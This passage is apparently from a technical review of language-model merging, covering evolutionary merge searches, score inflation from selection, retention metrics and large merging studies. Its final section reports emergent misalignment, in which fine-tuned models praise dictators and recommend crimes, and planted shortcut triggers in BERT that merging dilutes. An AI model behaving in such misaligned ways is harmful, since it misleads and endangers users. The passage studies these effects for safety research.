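Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems. The best fine-tuned model scored 43.2, well below the evolved recipe's 52.0, and fine-tuning often damaged general Japanese ability. They conclude that fine-tuning may need more data. But each fine-tuning run made only three passes over the problems, while the search made a thousand. The search also had three parents to combine, while each fine-tuned model started from one. Fine-tuning the merge made without search, which already scored 35.2, would have been a closer comparison.

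### Breeding from merged models

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, turned to the second design. Their algorithm, M2N2, keeps an archive of models that at first contains only the original parents. It repeatedly picks two, merges them, and adds the offspring if it beats the worst model in the archive. To merge A and B, it draws a mixing weight λ and a split point at random. In simplified form, the offspring is

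(1 − λ)A + λB before the split, and λA + (1 − λ)B after it.

The actual algorithm uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. With λ = 0, the offspring has A's weights before the split and B's after it, like chromosomes exchanging segments. With λ = 0.5, every weight is an equal blend, so the split makes no difference. As offspring become parents, the splits accumulate, and different stretches of a model can end up with quite different mixtures.

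Ordinary selection soon fills an archive with near-copies of its best model, after which merging achieves little. M2N2 counters this by making each question a limited resource. If s is a model's score on a question and z is the total score of the whole archive on it, the model's fitness is the sum over all questions of

c × s / z,

where c, the question's capacity, is 1 when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose models A, B and C each answer the first two of three questions, and D answers only the third. By a plain count, A, B and C have 2 points and D has 1, so D would be the first to go. When models share the points, A, B and C get ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ each and D gets 1.

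M2N2 also chooses mates. It draws the first parent according to fitness and the second according to how well it does where the first does badly:

attraction of A to B = sum over questions of (c / z) × max(s_B − s_A, 0).

In the example, A's attraction to D is 1 and its attraction to B is 0, because B solves nothing that A does not.

### Results from random and trained parents

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks to read handwritten digits, starting from random weights. M2N2 clearly beat the other merging methods and roughly matched CMA-ES, which here adjusted all 19,210 weights directly and took about 15 times as long. They describe this as the first use of merging to produce models from scratch, but the runs also used random mutation to supply new weight values. The split points and mate choice made little difference in these runs.

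Both mattered when the algorithm used no mutation and the parents were two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. Accuracy was much lower without split points.

The language-model experiments combined a model specialized in mathematics with one trained to act as an agent, for example by shopping on a simulated website. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, and the table shows averages over three runs.

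| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Agent parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| CMA-ES, one mixing weight per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

The average hides a 34-point drop in mathematics by M2N2's best merge, which kept nearly all of the shopping skill. Routing each question to the right parent would have averaged 81.55.

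Abrantes and colleagues say that mate choice and split points are both crucial. The evidence for split points is reasonable, but removing mate choice lowered the score by only 0.45 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. They attribute the poor result of CMA-ES to its fixed layer boundaries. That cannot be the whole explanation, because M2N2 without split points did far better with no internal boundaries. CMA-ES could have produced a similar recipe by giving all 32 layers similar mixing weights, but it seems to have failed to find a good recipe within 1,000 evaluations.

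In a third experiment, with image generators, M2N2 slightly outperformed CMA-ES. The merged model also handled English prompts well, although the search had scored it only on Japanese ones. A search can therefore preserve abilities that the fitness score doesn't measure, as it did here, or weaken them, as happened to general Japanese ability in the evolved stack.

### What later generations can reach

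Feeding merged models back into the population does not necessarily make new models possible. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, search for the coefficients of a sum of task vectors, then use the best merged models as the parents of the next round. Suppose the first round yields task vectors of 0.6τ₁ + 0.4τ₂ and 0.2τ₁ + 0.9τ₂. Adding half of each in the second round gives 0.4τ₁ + 0.65τ₂, which the first round could have tried directly. Later rounds mainly change where the search looks. That can still be useful, and results got worse when Jiang and colleagues removed the rounds. (Their method also trains two small networks by gradient descent to propose coefficients, so "training-free" applies only to the language model.)

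Split points enlarge the range of possible models, because each segment can have its own coefficients. But straight-line averages and exchanges of segments cannot change a weight that is the same in all the parents. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, therefore treat the merged model as a starting point. Their program adds random noise to all its weights, tests ten noisy versions, and moves the model towards the better ones. They prove that the noise lets the search leave the region spanned by the parents, but not that better models lie in the directions it samples. Abrantes and colleagues had left mutation out of their language-model experiments because they considered random changes ineffective in large models.

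In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues merge two parent models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, which they call crossover. They then decompose the offspring's weight matrices and perturb only the first few singular values, which changes the strength of existing patterns but not the patterns themselves.

### Evolving the questions

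Dai and colleagues' system evolves the tasks as well as the models. A large language model writes new tasks, each with an answer and a scoring program, and makes them harder or easier depending on how many of the current models passed the earlier version. The system discards tasks that none of the models can solve. Another language model reads three answers from each new merge and rejects the merge if they are gibberish. Selection then favours models that solve different tasks from those solved by higher-scoring models.

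Dai and colleagues judge the resulting groups mainly by coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. On standard benchmarks, three evolved models with 7 billion weights each had 3.85% higher coverage than a single model with 72 billion weights, and eight had 9.78% higher. However, the groups had three or eight attempts at each question, while the large model had one.

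A fairer control is one ordinary small model that answers three or eight times. Across four families of models, the evolved groups beat this control by an average of 2.45% with three members and 2.04% with eight. Nearly all of that lead came from one family, DeepSeek. In the other three, the lead averaged 0.15% with three members and 0.37% with eight.

Coverage is also useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer. When a program had to choose one answer from a group of three evolved Qwen2 models, the group's score fell from 0.69% above the large model's to 6.32% below it. The search used no benchmark questions, but it depended on the larger model's knowledge, because that model wrote and checked the tasks.

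### The Darwin Family's claims

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe merged models that they built at VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul. Each recipe has 14 numbers. One of them, t, sets how far to trust a diagnostic that estimates how important each block of weights is for reasoning in each parent:

mixing weight = t × (diagnostic's value) + (1 − t) × (recipe's value).

A cheap substitute for fitness screens the recipes, and the program then builds and tests only a few finalists.

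Kim and colleagues' main model, with 27 billion weights, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, so its lead over the better parent is between one and two questions. The researchers averaged 30 runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of which questions happen to be in the set. They also used scores on reasoning benchmarks to choose between the finalists, and do not describe setting any GPQA questions aside for the final test.

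When they set t to 0, the score fell to 84.4%, below both parents' scores. They present this as evidence for the diagnostic. But they did not change the other 13 numbers, which had evolved alongside a t of about 0.56. A new search without the diagnostic might have found a better recipe.

The boldest claim is about a smaller model, Darwin-4B-Genesis. Kim and colleagues say it combines attention from a transformer with feed-forward parts from a Mamba-style model, which processes text by updating a running state. They also say it needed no retraining and outperformed both parents on selected reasoning benchmarks. Their program pairs blocks of weights by function, dimensions and shape, but blocks that match in these ways may still have their units in incompatible orders, which is the usual reason that merges of separately trained networks fail. Their summary also lists a lower GPQA score for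 Genesis (about 60%) than for one of its parents (85.0%), although the parent's score may come from a majority vote over eight answers.

Kim and colleagues cite public leaderboard entries from April 2026 for their models with 27 and 31 billion weights. They cite none for Genesis, so the cross-architecture result rests on their own report. They acknowledge that their high-performing models still require parents with a common base.

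### How selection inflates scores

Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a program scores each on 200 questions. The standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 3.2 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would score around 61%. On new questions it would fall back to 50%. Real candidates resemble one another and tend to get the same questions right, which reduces this inflation. Using 1,069 questions instead of 200 would also reduce it, from about 11 points to about 5 by the same calculation.

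Jiang and colleagues published both kinds of score. They merged ten specialist models and searched for a separate recipe for each of eight benchmarks, usually with 200 questions for the search and 1,000 for the test. The table shows how many points each winning recipe gained over the base model.

| Benchmark | Gain on search questions | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 1.7 |
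| HellaSwag | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| GSM8K | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| NLGraph | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| AbstainQA | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The large gains on GSM8K (mathematics) and NLGraph (problems about networks of points and lines) were real, but nearly all of the gain on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, disappeared. The search scores reported for MMLU-Pro are all multiples of 1/70, so the search set apparently had only 70 questions, of which the winning recipe answered 30 correctly and the base model 19.

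Jiang and colleagues also searched for one recipe to suit all eight benchmarks. They report an average of 0.380, compared with 0.364 for ordinary task arithmetic, but both averages include questions used in the search. On the test questions alone, the base model averaged 0.327, task arithmetic 0.347 and the recipe 0.355, so the search improved on a much simpler method by less than a point.

One remedy is to change the questions during the search. In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a new sample each time, which reduces overfitting because a recipe cannot keep benefiting from one lucky set. Building on M2N2, they also remove small weights from the models and reward sparsity in the fitness score, which leaves gaps for the other parent's weights to fill. Their best version scored 79.8% in mathematics, compared with 74.2% for a plain average,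 but 17.0% on a multilingual test, compared with 18.5%. Drawing new samples therefore doesn't stop a search from improving one skill at the expense of another.

A public leaderboard can also become a fitness set. Akiba and colleagues describe Automerger, a project that repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of a leaderboard, and predict that its successful merges would increasingly overfit the leaderboard's tests.

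### Running a search

A search is worth running only if it beats the parent models, their plain average and a task arithmetic merge with a tuned coefficient, so anyone starting one should score those first. The search then needs one set of questions for measuring fitness, another for choosing between finalists and a third for the final test, with none taken from the parents' training data. Akiba and colleagues initially considered measuring fitness on the standard training problems, but open mathematics models had already trained on them, so the scores could not have been accurate.

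The fitness score should cover everything the merged model has to keep. If the score is an average, a large gain in one skill can offset a loss in another, so it is safer to set a minimum for each skill and reject any candidate that falls below it. Dispositions such as refusal also need their own minimums.

Most of the computing time goes to evaluations, as Crisostomi points out. That time is roughly the number of candidates times the number of questions times the time per answer. Abrantes and colleagues needed about a day on four high-end graphics cards for 1,000 evaluations of a model with 7 billion weights. Searching for a recipe with only one or two numbers per parent takes fewer candidates. If the recipe consists only of mixing weights, Bayesian optimisation is another option. It uses the scores so far to choose which recipe to try next, and Song and Zheng report that it gives competitive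 merges with far fewer evaluations than evolution.

The stopping rule should be set before the search begins. A simple rule is to stop after a fixed number of candidates, or earlier if the best score on the second set of questions has not improved for, say, ten batches. In their search for a layer order, Akiba and colleagues ran 100 batches and kept the version that scored highest on 200 problems outside the fitness set. Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates that score too, though usually less than the fitness score, because there are fewer versions to choose from.

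The third set should therefore stay unused until a single model remains. If the final score is disappointing and the developer adjusts the recipe, those test questions have influenced the selection, and the next model should be tested on new ones. Repeating the whole search with a few different random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck.

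## Measuring which trained skills survive

A merged model that scores 80% on a test may have kept most of what one parent learned, or none of it. The answer depends on how well the base model does on the same test. Retention therefore counts only the part of the score that fine-tuning added:

retention = (merged − base) / (parent − base).

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the base model guesses and scores 50%. The parent scores 90% and the merged model 80%. The merged model has kept 30 of the parent's 40 extra points, so retention is 0.75. Many papers instead divide the merged model's score by the parent's, which gives 0.89. If the merged model had lost everything the parent learned and scored 50%, that ratio would still be 0.56, while retention would be 0.

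A reader can convert a published ratio into retention if the base model's score is available. With f = base / parent,

retention = (ratio − f) / (1 − f).

In the example, f is 0.56, so a ratio of 0.89 becomes 0.75. The closer f is to 1, the more the ratio overstates how much of the trained skill survives the merge. The base has to be the model the parents were fine-tuned from. If a developer made the specialists from an instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests), the floor is that model's score, not the raw pretrained model's.

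Retention usually lies between 0 and 1. It exceeds 1 if the merged model beats the parent and is negative if the merged model does worse than the base. It becomes useless when the parent barely improved on the base, because the formula then divides by a small, noisy number. When the parent is worse than the base, even the sign is misleading. With a base at 55%, a parent at 54% and a merged model at 56%, retention is −1, although the merged model is the best of the three.

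The same problem can make an average over several tasks meaningless. Suppose the base scores 40% on one task, the parent 80% and the merged model 70%, and that on another task the scores are 70%, 71% and 68%. Retention is 0.75 on the first task and −2 on the second, so the average is −0.63. Adding up the gains before dividing gives (30 − 2) / (40 + 1) = 0.68, which is a fairer summary. Publishing all three scores for every task is safer still.

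### What to compare a merge with

Evaluating any merged model requires comparing it with each parent, the base model, and a single model trained jointly on all the parents' data. The comparisons with the parents and the base model measure how much of each trained skill the merged model retains. The comparison with the jointly trained model helps separate the loss caused by merging from the loss caused by using one set of weights for every task.

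Suppose the specialists average 90% on their own tasks and the merged model averages 80%. If a jointly trained model scores 82%, even a perfect merge rule might recover little more. If it scores 90%, a single set of weights can match the specialists, and the merge lost those ten points. Ilharco and colleagues' merge of eight image models was close to the second case, since the jointly trained model nearly matched the specialists. People who merge downloaded models often can't make this comparison because they don't have the training data.

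### Merging whatever is public

Hugging Face hosts fine-tuned versions of every popular base model, and merging a handful of them might improve the base model with little compute. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested this on four open models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion weights) and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 and 8 billion). They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The set for the smallest model included specialists in mathematics, coding and other languages, as well as, judging by their names, a smart-home assistant and a model that evaluates offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*.

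They drew 15 random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 parents for each base model, and also merged all 12. They tested every merge rule on the same groups. The score was average accuracy on 16 benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and factual knowledge, on which the four base models averaged 55.3%. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points, averaged over the four base models. TSV-Merge is the Task Singular Vectors method, and Iso-C gives every pattern in the summed weight changes the same strength.

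| Parents | Task arithmetic: merges that beat the base | Task arithmetic | TIES | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | +0.11 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | +0.18 | −2.04 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 | +0.17 | −2.00 | −2.70 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.93 | +0.17 | −2.14 | −3.73 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

A fifth rule, Model Stock, moves from the base towards the parents' average by an amount that depends on the angles between their task vectors. It gained no more than 0.36 points on any base model. The sixth, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker patterns in a merge made by another rule. When added to task arithmetic, it lost 4.52 points with two parents and gained 1.07 with twelve. Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic reliably brings gains, and that these gains are small. The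 perfect success rates are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because any two groups of ten drawn from the same twelve models share at least eight members.

The winning rule was averaging, since the software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of 12 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 0.29 times as long as each one. The merged models therefore stayed close to the base. Multiplying the averaged change by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly affected accuracy, but multiplying it by 10 did serious damage. When Hitit and colleagues added the task vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose.

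The averaged model's improvement over the base is still surprising, because a single fine-tuned version scored, on average, 1.11 points below its base. The division of task vectors into common and private parts may explain this. If most of the damage that fine-tuning does to general ability is private to each parent, averaging reduces it while fully preserving any small improvement that many parents share.

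The study may underrate the other merging rules. TIES did best at 0.1, the smallest coefficient that Hitit and colleagues tried. TSV-Merge and Iso-C ran with a coefficient of 1 and moved the weights several times as far as averaging did. The study swept coefficients only for task arithmetic and TIES, so a smaller value might have reduced the losses from TSV-Merge and Iso-C. Hitit and colleagues also chose the settings on the same benchmarks they used for the results, although averaging had little to gain from this because its curve was so flat.

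Their claim that task arithmetic usually beats the best single parent is harder to accept, because the figures behind it cannot all be right. For the smaller Qwen3 model, they list nine of the twelve single parents as scoring higher than the best one. They also give the best parent a score of 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, even though three parents beat the base. The results for the other base models contain similar contradictions. The comparison with the base does not depend on these figures.

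The study measures how merging public models at random affects general ability, not whether trained skills survive. Only 12 of the 48 parents beat their own base model on average, so the other 36 had no overall gain to keep. None of the 16 benchmarks involves writing a program, so a merge could have kept all of a coding specialist's skill without any effect on its score. Hitit and colleagues also ran the tests without chat templates, the markup used in training chat models, which may have lowered some of the parents' scores.

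### Specialists trained for merging

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model with 111 billion weights, describes the opposite case, in which one company trained the parents in order to merge them. Cohere made a general instruction-following model, then fine-tuned six specialists from it for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and general long-document work. It averaged their weights, trained six new specialists from the result using rewards and preference data, and averaged those as well.

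Cohere's engineers chose the mixing weights by hand, giving a specialist model more weight when the merged model was weak in its field. This usually improved the merged model in that field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. More complicated merging methods, including task vectors, brought no significant improvement. As in an evolutionary search, evaluation was the bottleneck, because the engineers tracked hundreds of measures.

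The merged model lost only 1.8% on average compared with the specialists. The great majority of its scores were within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some were higher. These results are excellent, but they don't show retention, the share of a specialist's gain over the shared instruction-following model that survives merging. Suppose a specialist scores 80 and the merged model scores 1.8% less, or 78.6. If the shared model had scored 70 on that test, retention would be 0.86. If it had scored 77, retention would be only 0.52. In its discussion of merging, Cohere compares the merged model with the specialists, but not with the shared starting model or a jointly trained one. All the figures are also the company's own, and many come from internal tests.

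A small amount of further training at a low learning rate raised many of the merged model's scores to the specialists' level or above. Cohere interprets this to mean that merging combines the skills but leaves their internal representations slightly misaligned, and that a few small updates realign them. The training could also have retaught some of the lost skill. Giving the shared starting model the same few steps would help distinguish these explanations, since it should improve much less than the merged model if the merge already contained the skills.

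The most favourable evidence on models that handle images, sound and video as well as text comes from *OptMerge* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark keeps the training and evaluation tasks separate and includes specialists in geometry, reading charts, answering questions about pictures, reading text in images, and locating objects. Some specialists were adapters and others were fully fine-tuned models. The paper compared ten merge rules and added its own, which removes noise from the task vectors and then adjusts the merged vector to reduce interference between them. This rule needs no training data and brought an average gain of 2.48%.

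They also merged vision, audio and video models that share a language model, and found that combining inputs worked better than using any one kind alone. This doesn't show that the merged model kept its parents' skills, because a video has both pictures and a soundtrack, and a model can benefit from two sources of information even if it has lost some skill with each. An average gain of 2.48% does not measure how much of each parent's skill survived either. *SSAM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that combining weights directly across different kinds of input still often lowers performance, even with Wei and colleagues' rule.

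### How the parents were made

The most obvious difference between these results is how much control the people doing the merging had over the parent models. Cohere started every specialist from the same instruction-following model and included a little data from the other fields in each one's training. It also tried merges that left out one specialist at a time, to find any that were harming the rest. Some of this harm came from small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' shared data, much like the conflict between "yes" and "1" in Gilestro's experiments. When Cohere found such a conflict, it could retrain the specialist differently.

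Cohere found that under some merge rules, merging the models with the highest reasoning scores made the combined model worse. It got better results by first merging several reasoning models with instruction-following ones and using those trial merges to decide which candidates to keep. Cohere concludes that consistency between the merged models matters more than how good each one is.

Hitit and colleagues could do none of this with finished public models. They did run a smaller comparison using only specialists in mathematics or medicine as parents. Merging both kinds together gave almost the same scores in each field as merging that field's specialists alone. They take this to confirm that unclear and conflicting roles caused the poor results in the main experiment. But because they compared merges only with each other, the results show that adding a second field lowered scores little, without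 showing how much was already lost by merging specialists within one field.

Merging public models doesn't necessarily lose their skills. When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of text models from Hugging Face, each with a well-defined task, the merges kept nearly all of the specialists' scores. The two large studies also differ in more than their parents' training. Cohere's model was almost 14 times the size of the largest ones that Hitit and colleagues merged. Cohere measured whether a merge stays close to its specialists, while Hitit and colleagues measured whether it beats the base on general tests, and a merge could easily do the first without the second. An experiment could separate these causes by making some merges from clean specialists and others from random public models, all with the same base, and scoring every merge on its parents' own tasks.

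### More parents, larger models and better bases

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, varied these factors one at a time. They used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each version on each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising, identifying paraphrases and answering questions from memory, which made 64 specialists. They then merged 2, 4, 6 or 8 specialists at a time under four rules, with three random choices of tasks for each combination, making 384 merges.

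For the 8-billion-weight model with a plain base, merging eight parents instead of two cut the merged model's score from 0.66 of the specialists' level to 0.39. With an instruction-tuned base, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models also merged better, with a few exceptions, and could take in more parents before their scores dropped. With the largest instruction-tuned model, all four merging rules gave similar results, so averaging worked as well as the more elaborate rules. Cohere's experience with simple averaging at an even larger scale is consistent with this.

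Yadav and colleagues conclude that strong bases make merging easier. Their scores are ratios, however, and an instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks before any specialist training. Suppose that the plain base scored 20% of the specialists' level and the instruction-tuned one 80%. These floors are invented, but they show how much is at stake:

| Base | Ratio with 2 parents | Ratio with 8 parents | Retention with 2 | Retention with 8 |
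|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, f = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Instruction-tuned, f = 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With these floors, the two bases would lose their parents' gains at nearly the same rate, and most of the better base's apparent advantage would be skill it had before fine-tuning. Comparisons between model sizes need the same caution, since larger models usually do better without fine-tuning. A strong base is still the right choice for someone who only wants a good final model, regardless of how much of the parents' gains survives.

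This problem doesn't affect the results on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, because Yadav and colleagues divided those scores by the base model's score. Most merges did better than the base model. With instruction-tuned models of 24 billion weights or more, merges of more than six specialists also did better than the jointly trained model. The plain 64-billion-weight model improved by about 30%, but Yadav and colleagues attribute much of that gain to how poorly it did before merging.

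Hitit and colleagues' experiments show no consistent effect of size, though they cover a much narrower range of sizes. Averaging all 12 parents gained 0.89 points for the smaller Llama model and 1.56 for the larger, but 0.88 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.74 for the larger. Each base model had its own set of parents, so this is weak evidence either way.

Adding parents lowered scores for Yadav and colleagues and raised them for Hitit and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Yadav and colleagues tested each merge on its own parents' tasks, so every additional parent added a task to the test and diluted the changes that supported the earlier tasks. Hitit and colleagues used the same general benchmarks throughout, where dilution probably removed mostly damage.

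*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a merged model's cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text, approaches a floor as the number of parents, k, increases. The floor is lower for larger models. The gains shrink roughly as 1/k, and differences between merges with the same number of parents shrink too. If the remaining distance to the floor is proportional to 1/k, four parents close three quarters of the gap between a single parent's loss and the floor, and the next four close only another eighth. The pattern held for averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. It can help a developer decide when to stop adding parents, but a lower average loss doesn't guarantee that any particular skill has survived, so each skill still needs its own test.

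### Which skills keep or lose most

Cohere's merges give the clearest comparison between fields. General ability and answering from retrieved documents survived best, and code survived worst. Mathematical reasoning stayed within a few percentage points of the specialist model on most benchmarks. Code may suffer more because a single mistake can ruin a whole program, while a slightly higher error rate hardly affects questions with one-word answers. If merging lowers the chance that each line is correct from 99.5% to 99%, and errors are independent, the chance of a faultless 50-line program falls from 78% to 61%.

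"Code" is also too broad a category. The table compares Cohere's code specialist with the finished Command A model on several tests.

| Test | Code specialist | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (MBPP+) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 85.4 | 80.2 |
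| Writing COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Translating COBOL into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |

The biggest losses are in COBOL, an old business programming language, and in database queries, while the finished model is better at repairing software. These scores don't isolate the effect of the merge, because Cohere trained the merged model further before release, partly on code. They do show that an average over coding tests could hide the loss of a narrow skill that a user depends on.

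Other experiments don't support a fixed ranking of skills. Mathematics survived well in Cohere's merges but badly in Abrantes and colleagues' merge with a web-shopping agent. General Japanese ability improved in Akiba and colleagues' evolved mixture but declined in their evolved stack of layers. How well a skill survives evidently depends on the skill itself, the other parent models, the merge rule and the scores that guided the search.

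The evidence on factual recall is the thinnest. In Hitit and colleagues' experiments, TSV-Merge and Iso-C lost accuracy on general-knowledge and medical examination questions as the number of parents grew, while averaging did not. But most of that knowledge was probably already in the base model, so those losses are better described as forgetting than as a failure to inherit. The Iso-C merge of all 12 small Llama models gained 13% on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects, but lost an average of 2.48 points across all the benchmarks. Yadav and colleagues trained specialists to answer questions from memory, but their main results are averages across all eight kinds of specialist.

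A cleaner test would fine-tune one parent on invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, and then ask the merged model for those facts in questions without answer choices. The base model would score close to zero, so the simple ratio and retention would be almost the same. Apart from a few lucky guesses, any correct answers would have to come from that parent.

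## Testing for behaviour that was never a training target

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that none of the training examples contained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the best-known case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

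A merged model can inherit behaviour that its parent models acquired as a by-product of fine-tuning, and a test of the skills they were trained on would not detect it. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, therefore tested each merged model for both the behaviour that fine-tuning had targeted and a behaviour that had emerged as a side effect.

Most of Zhou and Rodolà's tests used publicly released adapters for two language models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. The broad test has eight general questions, on topics such as boredom and making money quickly. The narrow test sets the same questions in the adapter's field. For the medical adapters, the bored person is in a hospital and the person who wants quick money is a doctor.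 Another language model judges every answer, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below a set level for alignment. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves, and they recommend the medical results to anyone who doubts those questions.

They merged each misaligned adapter with a partner by taking a weighted average of their weight changes, with λ as the partner's share. Before merging, they rescaled the partner's changes in each part of the network to the same length as the misaligned adapter's. Otherwise, λ = 0.3 could dilute the misaligned adapter slightly with one partner and drastically with another.

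### Shared and unshared misalignment

The table shows how much broad misalignment survived merging. For a misaligned partner, 100% means the merged model is as misaligned as the weighted average of its parents. For a benign partner, trained on an unrelated harmless task, 100% means the merged model is as misaligned as the original adapter.

| λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
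|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept 83–96% of the trait at every mixing weight, even though one parent had been trained on medicine and the other on finance. The division into common and private parts would predict this, since averaging keeps whatever the parents share. When one parent is benign, the misaligned parent's change is private, so an equal mix halves it. The behaviour nevertheless fell by about 99%, which suggests a threshold like the one in the earlier refusal example, where averaging took an internal signal below the level that triggers refusal.

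Separate evidence suggests that misaligned models have something in common. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5, which other researchers had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In all three, training had shifted the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites similar findings but notes that it is unclear whether the same attention heads produce the misalignment in each model. Parent models can also share a direction in their activations even if training changed their weights in different ways, so the merges are more direct evidence.

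The same pattern had appeared earlier in much smaller models. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They planted a shortcut in part of the training data, such as a special symbol that always accompanied one of the two labels. They then averaged pairs of models with different shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary reviews held up, while both shortcuts faded when the two models were weighted about equally. If the models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared one remained with a small loss and the other two faded. An average of six models with six different shortcuts lost practically all of them and did slightly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all the data kept most of the shortcuts.

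Zaman and colleagues also trained two models to classify tweets, each on skewed data. Men had written 80% of the tweets labelled positive in one training set, and young people had written 80% of them in the other. Averaging the two models cut the gap between predictions for younger and older authors from 0.185 to 0.063, and the gap between men and women from 0.122 to 0.047, while lowering accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The mixing weights were chosen separately for each bias, so no single merge achieved both reductions. Training one model on the combined data left a smaller gender gap than merging did (0.033) but a larger age gap (0.099).

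The third experiment measured memorisation of training text. It used three copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were the same for all three. The base model scores 1 on the memorisation measure, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each fine-tuned copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model made by averaging their weights scored about 0.66 on articles used to train only one copy, but 0.24 on the shared ones. Merging may help to hide a private detail that occurs in one copy's training data, but it does almost nothing to hide a detail that occurs in the data for every copy.

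All of this work uses BERT and GPT-2, and the only merge rule is averaging. The results agree with Zhou and Rodolà's on models many times larger, which makes the general pattern more credible. Merging with a different model removes a trait only if that model doesn't have it too.

### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

When only one parent was misaligned, merging usually weakened the broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two in 28 settings, using four adapters at seven mixing weights each. The merged model kept significantly more of the narrow behaviour than of the broad one in 22 settings, and significantly less in none. In the medical version of Qwen at λ = 0.4, for example, 37% of the narrow behaviour remained but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Most of the six settings without a significant difference were at the ends of the mixing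 range, where both behaviours were either largely intact or almost gone.

The order also held with two more benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieving documents. They gave 22 clear results in another 28 settings, again with no reversals. Moving the cut-offs for the judge's alignment and coherence scores reduced the number of clear results in the first set from 22 to as few as 19, but never reversed one.

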